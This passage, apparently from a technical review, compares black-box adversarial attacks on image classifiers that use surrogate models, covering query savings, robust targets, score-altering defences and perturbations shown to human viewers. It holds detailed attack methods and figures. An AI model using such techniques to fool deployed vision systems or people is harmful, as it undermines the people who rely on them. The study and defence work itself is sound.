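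### Earlier attacks with hand-set weights

Biased Boundary Attack (BBA), published in 2019, extends an attack that walks randomly along the decision boundary towards the original image. Among other changes, it biases each step towards a surrogate's gradient, with a strength between 0 and 1 that the attacker chooses in advance. The recommended strength is 0.3, regardless of how good the surrogate is.

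SQBA, from 2024, switches between the surrogate and random search. Park, Miller and McLaughlin, in *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack*, combine the two gradient estimates as

v = β·v_surrogate + (1 − β)·v_random

but allow β to be only 1 or 0. The attack starts with β = 1 and switches to random directions when the useful step length becomes small, a sign that the surrogate has stopped helping. To get a varied set of surrogate gradients, the attacker computes them at several points between the original image and an adversarial example made on the surrogate, then chooses the one that brings the perturbed image closest to the original.

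Park and colleagues tested attacks under very small query limits, counting an attack as successful if the perturbation's length was at most 10% of the image's. On VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, SQBA succeeded on 65.5% of images within 100 queries and 80.9% within 1,000. At the same limits, BBA succeeded on 6.3% and 40.6%, and Sign-OPT on 11.4% and 15.7%.

Most of SQBA's advantage probably came from starting with an example made on the surrogate. About four-fifths of its attacks that succeeded within 1,000 queries had done so within 100. Park and colleagues started BBA from random noise, although it also had a surrogate available. They acknowledge that SQBA performs worse when the surrogate's gradients differ from the target's.

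### Results on ImageNet

Ma and colleagues compared their attacks with 11 others on 1,000 ImageNet images, using eight target models. The table gives average l2 distortion in untargeted attacks after 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 queries. The single surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 when the target was Inception-v4, and ResNet-50 when the target was ViT. GeoDA uses no surrogate and searches smooth, low-frequency patterns.

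| Attack | Inception-v4: 1,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 | ViT: 1,000 / 5,000 / 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 86.7 / 18.3 / 8.8 | 51.1 / 8.6 / 4.6 |
| GeoDA | 29.2 / 12.5 / 9.7 | 18.9 / 8.0 / 6.3 |
| BBA | 38.8 / 18.8 / 14.2 | 29.8 / 12.6 / 9.6 |
| SQBA | 26.1 / 11.2 / 7.4 | 21.7 / 7.7 / 5.2 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 82.0 / 12.8 / 5.8 | 50.2 / 9.5 / 4.9 |
| Prior-OPT | 49.3 / 5.7 / 4.0 | 42.8 / 8.8 / 5.2 |
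| Prior-OPT, two surrogates | 42.5 / 3.9 / 3.1 | 26.5 / 4.9 / 3.6 |
| Prior-OPT, transferred start | 22.9 / 6.6 / 4.5 | 29.1 / 8.2 / 5.0 |

Prior-OPT did much better than BBA and SQBA on Inception-v4 at the larger limits, but the comparison is somewhat unfair to BBA. To isolate the surrogate's contribution, Ma and colleagues turned off BBA's two other modifications, low-frequency noise and masks that concentrate changes in certain regions.

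At 1,000 queries, the starting point matters more than how an attack weights its prior. Starting from an adversarial example made on the surrogate cut Prior-OPT's distortion on Inception-v4 from 49.3 to 22.9. The same start brought SQBA to 22.7 and BBA to 26.3. By 10,000 queries, the weighting mattered more, and Prior-OPT had reached 4.5, SQBA 7.0 and BBA 11.3. Prior-OPT did slightly better from a random start by then, reaching 4.0. The transferred start may lead the search into a region where small changes of direction no longer help much.

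Distortion falls as an attack makes more queries, so differences in distortion can be converted into queries saved. The next table shows how many queries Prior-OPT, with one surrogate and a random start, needed to match the distortion Sign-OPT reached after 10,000 queries.

| Target | Surrogate | Sign-OPT's distortion at 10,000 | Queries Prior-OPT needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | 4.8 | 2,000–3,000 |
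| Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | 8.8 | 3,000–4,000 |
| SENet-154 | ResNet-50 | 5.1 | 5,000–6,000 |
| GC ViT | ConViT | 7.2 | 5,000–6,000 |
| ViT | ConViT | 4.6 | 6,000–7,000 |
| ViT | ResNet-50 | 4.6 | more than 10,000 |

The surrogate cut queries by 70% to 80% when it and the target were two closely related networks, but gave no reduction when the surrogate was convolutional and the target was a transformer. ConViT, a transformer designed to behave somewhat like a convolutional network, was a much better surrogate for ViT than ResNet-50. These figures count only queries, not computing time. On the hardware Ma and colleagues used, a 10,000-query attack on ResNet-101 took 342 seconds per image with Prior-OPT and 112 with Sign-OPT.

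Ma and colleagues found that adding surrogates lowered Prior-OPT's distortion. Against a Swin transformer, its distortion after 5,000 queries was 16.5 with ResNet-50 alone, 7.3 with ConViT added and 3.5 with five surrogates, compared with 20.7 for Sign-OPT. Most of the improvement from the second surrogate came from ConViT's greater similarity to the target. After 10,000 queries, ConViT alone reached 5.6, compared with 9.6 for ResNet-50 alone and 4.9 for the two together. Against ResNet-101, where the first surrogate was already closely related to the target, going from one surrogate to five lowered the distortion at 5,000 queries only from 2.8 to 1.9.

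Additional surrogates also helped against CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text from the internet. Ma and colleagues made it choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked it with surrogates trained only on ImageNet. After 10,000 queries, 19.4% of Sign-OPT's perturbations were within the l2 threshold of 12.3, compared with 51.4% for Prior-OPT with one surrogate, ResNet-50, and 89.8% with five. So a surrogate can help even when the target learned a different task from different data. However, the test included only images that CLIP and all five surrogates classified correctly, so it may overstate how similar the models are.

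### Where Prior-OPT loses its advantage

The paper's abstract claims a significant improvement over all 11 methods, but this holds mainly for untargeted l2 attacks on ImageNet. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, Prior-OPT scored 49.8 against Sign-OPT's 65.2 at 2,000 queries (lower is better), but 19.8 against Sign-OPT's 16.3 at 20,000. Prior-Sign-OPT eventually did better than both, reaching 11.7.

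Ma and colleagues suggest that binary searches waste queries when α is small, but an overhead of about 20% explains only part of the gap. On ViT, Prior-OPT's targeted distortion with ResNet-50 was 11.1 after 20,000 queries, while Sign-OPT had already reached 10.1 after 15,000. Prior-OPT may also be moving quickly into a region from which it cannot improve.

The l-infinity results show a similar pattern. After 10,000 queries, Prior-OPT with one surrogate had a higher average distortion than Sign-OPT on seven of the eight targets. On ViT, the average was 0.123 for Prior-OPT and 0.064 for Sign-OPT. Prior-Sign-OPT was slightly better than Sign-OPT on six of the eight.

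On CIFAR-10, SQBA and Prior-Sign-OPT performed best. The small images help explain why Prior-OPT lost its lead over Prior-Sign-OPT. With D = 3,072 and q = 200, Sign-OPT already has an expected cosine of 0.204. A prior with α = 0.1 raises it to 0.209 with Prior-Sign-OPT and 0.226 with Prior-OPT. The squared cosine is about 17% higher with Prior-OPT than with Prior-Sign-OPT, but at 20 queries per binary search, each estimate takes about 20% more queries.

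### ARS-OPT and PARS-OPT

Later work changed how the attacker uses the gradient estimates. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (Xu, Cheng and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presented ARS-OPT, which adds momentum to ray search, and PARS-OPT, which also uses surrogate priors. Both adapt Nesterov acceleration, a standard way of speeding up gradient descent.

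The attacker keeps the current direction θ and a second vector m that accumulates earlier steps. Each round has three stages:

1. Mix θ and m to get a direction slightly ahead of the current one.
2. Estimate the gradient of g there, using the sign trick for random directions and, in PARS-OPT, binary search for the priors.
3. Use the estimate to update θ, and a rescaled version of it to update m.

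The random part of the estimate is on average much shorter than the true gradient, and the rescaling corrects for this. In ARS-OPT, with 200 random directions in 150,528 dimensions, multiplying the estimate by about 1,180 makes its average equal to the true gradient. PARS-OPT rescales only the random part, because binary search has already measured the slopes along the priors.

Xu and colleagues prove that, for an idealised version of the attack and a smooth, convex g, the gap to the best possible distance after T rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/T². The corresponding rate for a variant of Sign-OPT is (ln T)/T, which is slower. With a real decision boundary, g may not be convex.

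The table gives average l2 distortions for untargeted attacks after 2,000 and 10,000 queries, then for targeted attacks after 20,000. The low-resolution versions draw their random directions from a 9,408-dimensional space. The surrogate was Inception-ResNet-v2 for attacks on Inception-v4 and ResNet-50 for attacks on Swin.

| Attack | Surrogate | Inception-v4 | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | none | 48.2 / 8.8 / 16.3 | 53.4 / 9.9 / 20.0 |
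| Prior-OPT | one | 18.1 / 4.0 / 19.8 | 39.5 / 9.6 / 19.5 |
| ARS-OPT | none | 46.6 / 9.3 / 12.7 | 41.9 / 7.2 / 7.0 |
| PARS-OPT | one | 14.0 / 3.8 / 13.7 | 29.3 / 5.0 / 7.3 |
| ARS-OPT, low resolution | none | 25.0 / 3.9 / 7.4 | 23.0 / 4.0 / 3.8 |
| PARS-OPT, low resolution | one | 19.6 / 3.5 / 7.8 | 23.9 / 4.3 / 4.3 |

Momentum made the poorly matched surrogate more useful on Swin. In untargeted attacks, adding ResNet-50 to Sign-OPT, which gives Prior-OPT, lowered the distortion at 10,000 queries by only 3%. Adding it to ARS-OPT, which uses momentum, gives PARS-OPT and lowered the distortion by 31%. On Inception-v4, where the surrogate already worked well, PARS-OPT improved on Prior-OPT mainly in the early queries.

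Low-resolution search reduced the need for a surrogate, as it did in score-based attacks. Low-resolution ARS-OPT, which uses no surrogate, matched Prior-OPT on Inception-v4 after 10,000 queries and did far better on Swin. Two older low-resolution attacks without surrogates, QEBA and CGBA-H, were also competitive, reaching 3.7 and 4.1 on Inception-v4. Neither was among the 11 attacks in the Prior-OPT paper, so the paper makes the surrogate look more necessary than it is at 10,000 queries.

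A well-matched surrogate still helped when queries were scarce. With both ResNet-50 and ConViT as surrogates, full-resolution PARS-OPT reached a distortion of 12.7 on Swin after 2,000 queries, while low-resolution ARS-OPT without a surrogate reached 23.0. In targeted attacks at 20,000 queries, however, the surrogate-free attack had the lowest distortion on both targets, and adding one or two surrogates increased it.

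## How much priors save against robust targets

Most of the savings described so far come from attacks on ordinary classifiers, which small perturbations fool easily. Against a robust target, every attack succeeds less often because fewer images have an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. The target's gradient may also have little in common with an ordinary surrogate's, which makes the transfer gradient a poor guide. The attacker may be able to fix this mismatch by choosing a different surrogate, but can do nothing about the shortage of adversarial examples.

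### Preprocessing defences

In the 2019 P-RGF paper, Cheng and colleagues attacked three defended ImageNet classifiers. The first compresses each image as a JPEG before classifying it, which discards fine detail. The second resizes and pads the image by random amounts, and the third passes it through a guided denoiser, a network trained to remove perturbations. The attacks used the same l2 budget and 10,000-query limit as the paper's main tests, but they smoothed the transfer gradient because smoothing works better against defended models. The table gives average queries over successful attacks, with success rates in brackets.

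| Attack | JPEG compression | Randomisation | Guided denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RGF | 3,126 (41.5%) | 3,259 (19.5%) | 3,569 (50.3%) |
| P-RGF | 2,419 (61.4%) | 2,153 (60.4%) | 2,858 (51.4%) |
| Low-resolution RGF | 2,828 (70.4%) | 2,819 (54.9%) | 2,230 (83.7%) |
| Low-resolution P-RGF | 2,120 (81.1%) | 1,816 (82.3%) | 1,784 (89.6%) |

The surrogate tripled the success rate against randomisation but barely changed it against the denoiser. With Huang and Zhang's correction for failed attacks, adding the surrogate to plain RGF cut the average number of queries by 34% for JPEG compression, 50% for randomisation and 8% for the denoiser. Low-resolution search without a surrogate did better than full-resolution P-RGF against two of the three defences.

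These results are weak evidence about robust targets, because a defence can make queries less informative without making the classifier much harder to fool. To measure a slope, RGF changes each value in the image by about 0.0001, a fortieth of one brightness level in an 8-bit image. JPEG compression rounds away much larger changes, so many of RGF's finite differences must be nearly useless. Low-resolution patterns survive compression better, which probably explains why they raised the success rate so much. Randomisation adds noise to every answer, and the noise can be much larger than the differences RGF measures. The attacker computes the transfer gradient on their own computer, so neither problem affects it.

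In 2018, a year before these tests, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences that obscure the gradient. The table also suggests that the three classifiers were not robust, since low-resolution P-RGF needed only their scores to fool each of them on more than 80% of images.

### TREMBA against adversarially trained models

Adversarial training changes the network's weights, so it is a better test of whether a prior still helps. Huang and Zhang attacked two adversarially trained targets, using surrogates that were also adversarially trained. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate was a wide residual network and the target was a ResNeXt that they trained by the same method. On ImageNet, both networks came from one earlier study, which combined adversarial training with layers that remove noise from the network's internal features. The l-infinity budget was 0.03125 and the limit was 50,000 queries.

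Reversing the correction formula removes the penalty for failed attacks from the paper's averages. For an attack with success rate sᵢ, a best success rate of s_max and a query limit of q\*,

average over successes = [s_max · corrected average − (s_max − sᵢ)·q\*] / sᵢ

For NES on CIFAR-10, this gives (0.4273 × 24,521 − 0.1056 × 50,000) / 0.3217, or about 16,200 queries. The "successes only" columns below come from this arithmetic and do not appear in the paper.

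| Attack | CIFAR-10: success | Corrected average | Successes only | ImageNet: success | Corrected average | Successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 32.2% | 24,521 | 16,200 | 29.7% | 26,526 | 10,200 |
| NES, transferred start | 32.9% | 20,735 | 12,000 | 32.8% | 20,446 | 4,600 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 5,500 | 38.8% | 14,605 | 4,000 |
| P-RGF | 22.4% | 25,818 | 3,800 | 32.5% | 17,926 | 270 |
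| P-RGF, transferred start | 20.9% | 27,222 | 3,400 | 31.0% | 19,262 | 60 |
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 2,500 | 49.6% | 5,985 | 5,300 |

By the corrected averages, TREMBA used 90% fewer queries than NES on CIFAR-10 and 77% fewer on ImageNet. Among successful attacks alone, it used about 84% fewer on CIFAR-10 and about 50% fewer on ImageNet. However, TREMBA succeeded on an extra 20% of the ImageNet images, which were probably harder and so raised its average. On the ImageNet images that both attacks solved, TREMBA therefore probably reduced queries by more than 50%.

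P-RGF does poorly by the corrected average, which penalizes failures, and that penalty makes up 99% of its ImageNet figure. It succeeded on slightly more ImageNet images than NES, and its successful attacks took about 270 queries, compared with 10,200 for NES. A robust surrogate can therefore save many queries against an adversarially trained target, at least on the more vulnerable third of the images. On the rest, P-RGF almost never succeeded, even with tens of thousands of queries left. TREMBA's search was slower but kept finding adversarial examples.

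When P-RGF started from a transferred perturbation, its successful attacks took only about 60 queries. Each update uses 20 samples, so most of these attacks must have ended within a few updates, and many probably succeeded on the first query. For these images, the perturbation from the surrogate already worked, and querying the target added little.

Successful attacks also take more queries against robust targets. For the 30% of images it attacked successfully on the robust ImageNet target, NES needed roughly ten times as many queries as on undefended targets at the same budget.

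AutoZOOM, whose autoencoder learns only from clean images, did better than NES on both robust targets, although it had done much worse on ordinary ImageNet classifiers. Huang and Zhang suspect that its low-frequency perturbations suit defended models better. They also tried a version of TREMBA that improves the latent code on the surrogate before querying the target, because a generator's first guess is weaker against a defended network. On ImageNet, this raised the success rate slightly, to 50.4%, and lowered the average to 4,771 queries. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell slightly and successful attacks needed more queries on average, although more of them finished within the first few queries.

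Huang and Zhang did not run the same attacks with ordinary surrogates, so their results don't show how much of the benefit depended on the surrogates being robust.

### Ordinary surrogates against robust targets

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared ordinary and robust surrogates on the same targets. Most of its defended targets came from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of mostly gradient-based attacks. It used 5,000 ImageNet images and an l-infinity budget of 4/255 (about 0.016), half of Huang and Zhang's.

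The first attacks targeted two versions of ResNet-50, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, and used only surrogates with ordinary training. BASES, with ten surrogates, succeeded on 81.1% of images for the ordinary network and 2.8% for the robust one. TREMBA, with four surrogates, fell from 89.6% to 3.6%. Of the attacks that use no surrogate, Square Attack succeeded on 16.1% of images for the robust network, and SignFlip, a label-only attack, on 4.3%.

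AutoAttack succeeded on 43.8% of images for the robust network, so at least that share had an adversarial example within the perturbation budget. Square Attack found more than a third as many, and TREMBA found about one-twelfth as many. A lack of adversarial examples therefore doesn't explain TREMBA's low success rate.

TREMBA was not short of queries, since it could use about 4,000 per image, compared with 1,000 for Square Attack. Quadrupling its number of updates raised its success rate only to 5.2%. When Djilani and colleagues quadrupled the local computation that BASES used to build each perturbation, its success rate stayed below 3%. Evidently, few of the perturbations that these attacks can produce fool the robust network at this budget.

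A larger perturbation budget helped TREMBA more than extra queries did. At 16/255, TREMBA succeeded on 32.7% of images against the robust ResNet-50, and BASES on 13.8%. Doubling the number of queries at that budget raised these rates to 37.8% and only 14.1%, respectively. An ordinary surrogate may therefore still suggest useful changes, but the attacker has to make them much larger.

The stronger defences on the leaderboard were even harder to attack. Against the four large models trained with extensive data augmentation, TREMBA and BASES with ordinary surrogates each succeeded on about 1% to 1.5% of images, and Square Attack succeeded on just under 9%. Within this group, making the model larger slightly reduced AutoAttack's success rate but had almost no effect on the success rates of the black-box attacks.

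### Matching the surrogate to the target

Djilani and colleagues then repeated the attacks with robust surrogates. Single-surrogate attacks used an adversarially trained WideResNet-101-2, and the ensemble attacks added Swin-B, a robust transformer. Each pair of figures in the table gives the success rate with ordinary surrogates, then with robust ones. MI-FGSM is a transfer attack that adds momentum to PGD.

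| Target | BASES | TREMBA | MI-FGSM | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 81.1% → 17.9% | 89.6% → 67.5% | 51.6% → 16.0% | – | – |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training | 2.4% → 12.0% | 4.1% → 10.6% | 1.0% → 12.4% | 20.6% | 50.5% |
| ConvNeXt-L, stronger defence | 1.2% → 12.0% | 1.5% → 4.9% | 0.6% → 9.7% | 8.6% | 26.0% |
| Swin-L, stronger defence | 1.3% → 12.6% | 1.3% → 4.4% | 0.5% → 8.9% | 8.7% | 26.0% |

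On Swin-L, robust surrogates raised BASES's success rate tenfold, to above Square Attack's rate and nearly half of AutoAttack's. TREMBA improved less, reaching 4.4%, which was lower than the 8.9% from MI-FGSM, an attack that doesn't use the target's outputs. Huang and Zhang reported much higher success rates for TREMBA, but with a perturbation budget twice as large, a limit of 50,000 queries and older targets, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

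BASES gained on Swin-L partly because its surrogate Swin-B is another size of the same design, from the same study and with the same defence. But MI-FGSM used only the WideResNet, a convolutional network from a different study, and its success rate on Swin-L still rose from 0.5% to 8.9%. Its ordinary surrogate was also a WideResNet-101-2, so the improvement came mainly from how the surrogate was trained. BASES also improved fivefold on ResNet-18, whose design has little in common with Swin-B's.

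LGV, a transfer attack, first trains the surrogate for several more rounds at a high learning rate and collects the resulting versions of the network. When Djilani and colleagues applied this procedure to their robust WideResNet, the robustness disappeared, and AutoAttack fooled all the collected versions on every image. Starting from the robust surrogate raised LGV's success rate on Swin-L only from 1.1% to 1.6%. GHOST, an attack that makes small random changes to the surrogate's internal connections, left most of the robustness intact, and its success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2%. Since both attacks started with the same robust network, the surrogate's robustness seems to explain the difference, rather than its architecture or training images.

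Djilani and colleagues also computed surrogate and target gradients on 1,000 ImageNet images and averaged the cosine similarity for each pair of models. Robust targets were better aligned with robust surrogates than with ordinary ones, even when the two models had very different designs and sizes. This cosine similarity is the same quantity as α in P-RGF, but they measured it on unperturbed images, and it can fall during an attack.

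The number of random queries that a transfer gradient replaces grows roughly with α², so even a modest difference in alignment matters. If ordinary surrogates had an alignment of only 0.01 with a robust target, for example, they would save very few queries, even though they might align closely with an ordinary target.

Djilani and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the different weaknesses of ordinary and robust networks. Ordinary networks share many weaknesses, and an attack on an ordinary surrogate mostly finds these. Adversarial training removes many of them, so the resulting perturbations fail against a robust target. An attack on a robust surrogate has to find weaknesses that remain after adversarial training, which other robust networks are more likely to share.

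A robust surrogate is a poor choice against an ordinary classifier. Switching to robust surrogates lowered the average success rate of all the attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 by 35 percentage points. LGV lost only six points, from 87.4% to 81.3%, as one would expect if its extra training had turned the robust surrogate back into an ordinary one.

This result applies to strongly robust surrogates. Djilani and colleagues regard other researchers' work on surrogates with only mild adversarial training as complementary to theirs. They did not test whether a mildly robust surrogate would be a good compromise for an attacker who doesn't know what kind of target to expect.

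A defence that combines ordinary and robust networks can also make ordinary surrogates more useful to an attacker. One target, ranked second on the leaderboard, mixed the outputs of a robust Swin-L and an ordinary ConvNeXtV2-L. AutoAttack succeeded about as often against this mixture as against the robust Swin-L alone. But BASES with ordinary surrogates succeeded on 4.8% of images, compared with 1.3% for the robust Swin-L, and MI-FGSM succeeded on 2.0%, compared with 0.5%. Djilani and colleagues suggest that the mixture's ordinary network is vulnerable to perturbations from ordinary surrogates.

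BlackboxBench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues published in 2025, covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based black-box attacks and includes both ordinary and adversarially trained models. Djilani and colleagues report the same pattern in its results, with better transfer when the surrogate and the target had compatible training. Their own study extends the comparison to newer and stronger defences.

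In principle, a score-based attacker could test which surrogate is better aligned with the target before choosing one. Comparing an ordinary and a robust surrogate with P-RGF's method of estimating α would take about a dozen queries, while attacking a robust target may take thousands. The result would apply only to the current image, and the attacker would have to repeat the test as the alignment changed.

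### From success rates to queries saved

RobustBlack measures how often each attack succeeds within its own limit, so its success rates don't show how many queries a prior saves. Square Attack could make 1,000 queries and TREMBA about 4,000, while BASES made only 20 updates to its weights, with roughly one query for each. The paper lists 2,000 model calls for BASES, but these are mostly computations on the surrogates, which use no queries. On Swin-L, BASES with robust surrogates therefore succeeded more often than Square Attack with perhaps a fiftieth of the queries.

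An attack can also save many queries despite a low success rate, as P-RGF did on Huang and Zhang's robust ImageNet target. Another attack with a higher final success rate may have used many more queries to solve the easy images. To measure the saving directly, researchers would have to record how many queries each attack needs to reach the same success rate on the same target, with and without the surrogate.

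RobustBlack comes closest to such a comparison on Swin-L. MI-FGSM with the robust surrogate submitted one image per attack and succeeded on 8.9% of images, while Square Attack succeeded on 8.7% after up to 1,000 queries. At this success rate, the surrogate saved up to about 1,000 random-search queries per image. The saving may be smaller, because Square Attack could have reached nearly the same success rate well before its limit. Djilani and colleagues also started Square Attack with squares covering 80% of the image, compared with 5% in its original ImageNet tests, and other settings might have worked better.

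The saving was smaller on the adversarially trained ResNet-18, where MI-FGSM succeeded on 12.4% of images and Square Attack on 20.6%. Square Attack's queries therefore found many adversarial examples that a single transferred image did not. An attacker with the robust surrogate could submit the transferred image first and run Square Attack only if it failed. This would add at most one query per image and avoid the whole search whenever the transfer worked.

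Even a perfect prior can't help with images that have no adversarial example within the perturbation budget. AutoAttack failed on 74% of the images it tried on Swin-L, despite having the target's gradients. Some of those images may have adversarial examples that it missed, but most of the queries a black-box attacker spends on them are probably wasted, whatever surrogate they use. If an attack spends its full 1,000 queries on each of these images, they contribute 740 queries to its average per image, which can be at most 1,000. A prior can therefore greatly reduce the queries used in successful attacks while having little effect on the total number of queries, unless the attacker gives up early on images that seem too difficult.

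### Defences that alter the answers

Some defences leave the classifier unchanged and make its scores less useful to an attacker. The simplest add random noise to the inputs or outputs. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh et al., 2026) points out that an attacker can overcome the noise by repeating queries and averaging the answers. Halving the noise this way takes four times as many queries, so noise should make a good transfer gradient more valuable. This may partly explain why the surrogate helped P-RGF so much against randomisation.

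Other defences mislead the attacker systematically. AAA, short for "Adversarial Attack on Attackers", adjusts the margin between the top two scores without changing the top class. Its simplest version divides the possible margins into intervals of length τ and reverses the order within each one. A true margin L is reported as

2⌊L/τ⌋τ + τ − L

where ⌊L/τ⌋ is L/τ rounded down. With τ = 4, for example, a true margin of 10 is reported as 10, but a true margin of 9 is reported as 11. The attacker has moved closer to a misclassification, but the scores make it look like a step backwards.

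An attacker who knows about this defence can look for changes that increase the reported margin. To prevent this, a later version of AAA uses a function that alternately rises and falls. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026, *Dashed Line Defense*) broke that version by switching between reducing and increasing the reported margin whenever the attack stopped making progress. The defended model's accuracy under attack fell from 61.7% to 41.5%.

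Fu and colleagues' own defence divides each interval into narrow bands. In some bands, the reported margin falls as the true margin falls, and in the others it rises. The attacker can't tell which kind of band the current image is in, so it can't rely on accepting changes that lower the reported margin or on accepting changes that raise it. Javeri and colleagues instead adjust the whole set of class probabilities so that the gradient an attacker infers from them points as far as possible from the true one. They keep the top class unchanged and limit the total change in the probabilities.

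How much the defence affects a surrogate-based attack depends on how the attack uses the target's scores. If the defence reverses the slope that P-RGF measures along the transfer gradient, P-RGF will reverse a helpful direction and move the wrong way. GFCS would similarly reject a useful step and accept its opposite. A well-aligned surrogate does little to prevent these errors, because both attacks rely more on the altered scores than on the surrogate.

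The simplest version of AAA and the dashed-line defence both keep the reported margin in the same interval as the true one, which makes large steps harder to hide. Any change in the true margin larger than τ must cross into another interval, so the attacker can still see its direction in the scores. In the example with τ = 4, even a fall from 10 to 7 crosses into another interval and is reported as a fall from 10 to 5. A step along a well-aligned transfer gradient is more likely to produce such a change than a random step of the same length, so surrogates could help an attacker get past these defences if the steps are long enough. The small finite differences in P-RGF would usually stay within one interval.

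An attacker can also ignore the scores. Fu and colleagues note that their defence has no effect on label-only attacks, because it never changes the predicted class. Prior-OPT, which needs only labels from the target, should therefore work as well as before, and transfer attacks are unaffected for the same reason. But if the target is also adversarially trained, both attacks would need a suitably robust surrogate.

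## Perturbations from vision models shown to people

A person classifying a picture is also a black box, because an experimenter can record the person's answer but cannot compute a gradient through the brain. Several research groups have made perturbations with image classifiers, added them to photographs and asked people what they saw. Most of these experiments are transfer attacks, so viewers' answers don't affect later images.

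Papers on this subject often describe the viewers as "fooled", a word that can cover three different outcomes:

- a bias, where people give the answer the surrogate predicts slightly more often than they otherwise would
- a misreport, where people name the wrong class on most trials although the picture still shows the original object
- a changed class, where the perturbation has redrawn the picture so thoroughly that the new answer is correct

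A bias of a few percentage points shows up only in averages over many trials, and it can exist even if nearly every viewer recognises nearly every picture.

### Large perturbations seen briefly

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their experiment to make transfer to people as likely as possible. They optimised each perturbation against ten convolutional networks together, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another one. They also put a layer in front of each network to imitate the retina, blurring the image more with distance from the centre of gaze. They set the amount of blur from measurements of macaque vision and the viewer's distance from the screen. The gradient therefore excluded fine detail that a person could not see.

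The l-infinity budget was 32 of the 255 brightness levels (about 0.125), four times the budget in TREMBA's main tests. People could see the perturbation, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that someone with time to look would still see the same thing in the picture.

The 38 participants chose between two classes in each session: cat or dog, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that cut short further processing. At this speed people make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a small effect can change their answers. The short display also leaves less time for feedback between brain areas, a kind of processing that the networks lack.

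Any strong noise might make people less accurate, so Elsayed and colleagues also flipped each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture. The flipped version has the same size and texture but no longer lines up with the object. On two networks outside the ensemble, the ordinary perturbations succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped ones changed less than 1.5% of answers.

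People made more errors with the ordinary perturbations than with the flipped ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) later reanalyzed the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Accuracy was lower with the ordinary perturbations than with the flipped ones for only 22 of 35 people with cats and dogs, 16 of 24 with spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 with the vegetables.

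Another condition tested whether the perturbation also controls which wrong answer people give. Participants saw a picture of something else, such as an aeroplane, and had to choose between two wrong answers, such as cat and dog. The perturbation pushed the picture towards one of them. In all three pairs, participants chose the answer the perturbation targeted more than half the time, and the effect was strongest for spiders and snakes. When Elsayed and colleagues divided the trials by response time, the bias was significant among the quick answers but not among the slow ones.

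This condition is better evidence of transfer than the extra errors, because a perturbation can also cause errors by covering the parts of the picture that distinguish a cat from a dog. The flipped control does not rule this out, since flipping moves the perturbation away from those parts. Veerabadran and colleagues raised this problem after repeating the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. The error rate was 13.5% with the ordinary perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones, a gap about as large as some estimates for brief displays. Either the perturbations hid useful detail or they also affect people who have unlimited time to look.

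### Small perturbations with unlimited viewing

Veerabadran and colleagues, who included many of the 2018 researchers, then reduced the perturbation budget to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels and removed the time limit. Given time to study a photograph of an omelette, a person will call it an omelette despite any faint pattern added to it, so the team showed two versions of the same photograph side by side and asked which looked more like a given class. Both versions contain the same object, so the object gives no reason to prefer either.

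The researchers made the perturbations with six networks. Because participants used their own screens, at different distances and angles, the optimisation rotated, resized and shifted the images at random. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments. The table gives examples of the comparisons and the 95% interval for how often people chose the version the networks favoured, averaged over the four budgets.

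| Two versions of one photograph | Question | Chose the predicted version |
|---|---|---|
| A cat, made more cat-like and less cat-like to the networks | Which looks more like a cat? | 53%–55% |
| Another object, pushed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | 55%–57% |
| Another object, pushed towards "cat" and towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat, or like a truck? | 55%–57% |

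In the first comparison, a perturbation might make a cat more cat-like just by sharpening the picture. In the second, the perturbation may be more visible than its mirror image. People did find pictures with the original perturbation more distorted, although a control experiment suggested that they were not choosing on that basis. A general preference for the sharper or noisier picture cannot explain the result of the comparison between "cat" and "truck", because people saw the same two pictures under both questions and their choices depended on which question they were asked.

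The bias grew with the budget but was already detectable at 2 brightness levels, where people chose the predicted version 52% of the time in the last experiment. A network that was not used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. If a viewer follows the perturbation on some trials and guesses evenly on the rest, a rate of 52% means following it on 4% of trials. A rate of 56%, typical of the average over all budgets, means 12%, and the network's rate means 71%. Inattentive participants would lower the human figure somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap this large.

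These results clearly reflect a bias, not a misreport. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single pictures, they made few errors even at the largest perturbation budget, 16.

The surrogates also predicted poorly which pictures would work best. Across images, the correlation between the human bias and that of a separate network was only 0.13 to 0.29. At a budget of 16, people choosing between a version made with convolutional networks and one made with vision transformers picked the transformers' version as more like the target class about 60% to 63% of the time. The transformers' perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely. The added retinal layer, which Elsayed and colleagues had thought important after examining a single cat picture, brought no clear improvement.

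Both groups mention the possibility of altering a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Neither tested it, and a small shift in people's choices towards "cat" does not show that such an attack would work.

### Perturbations from adversarially trained networks

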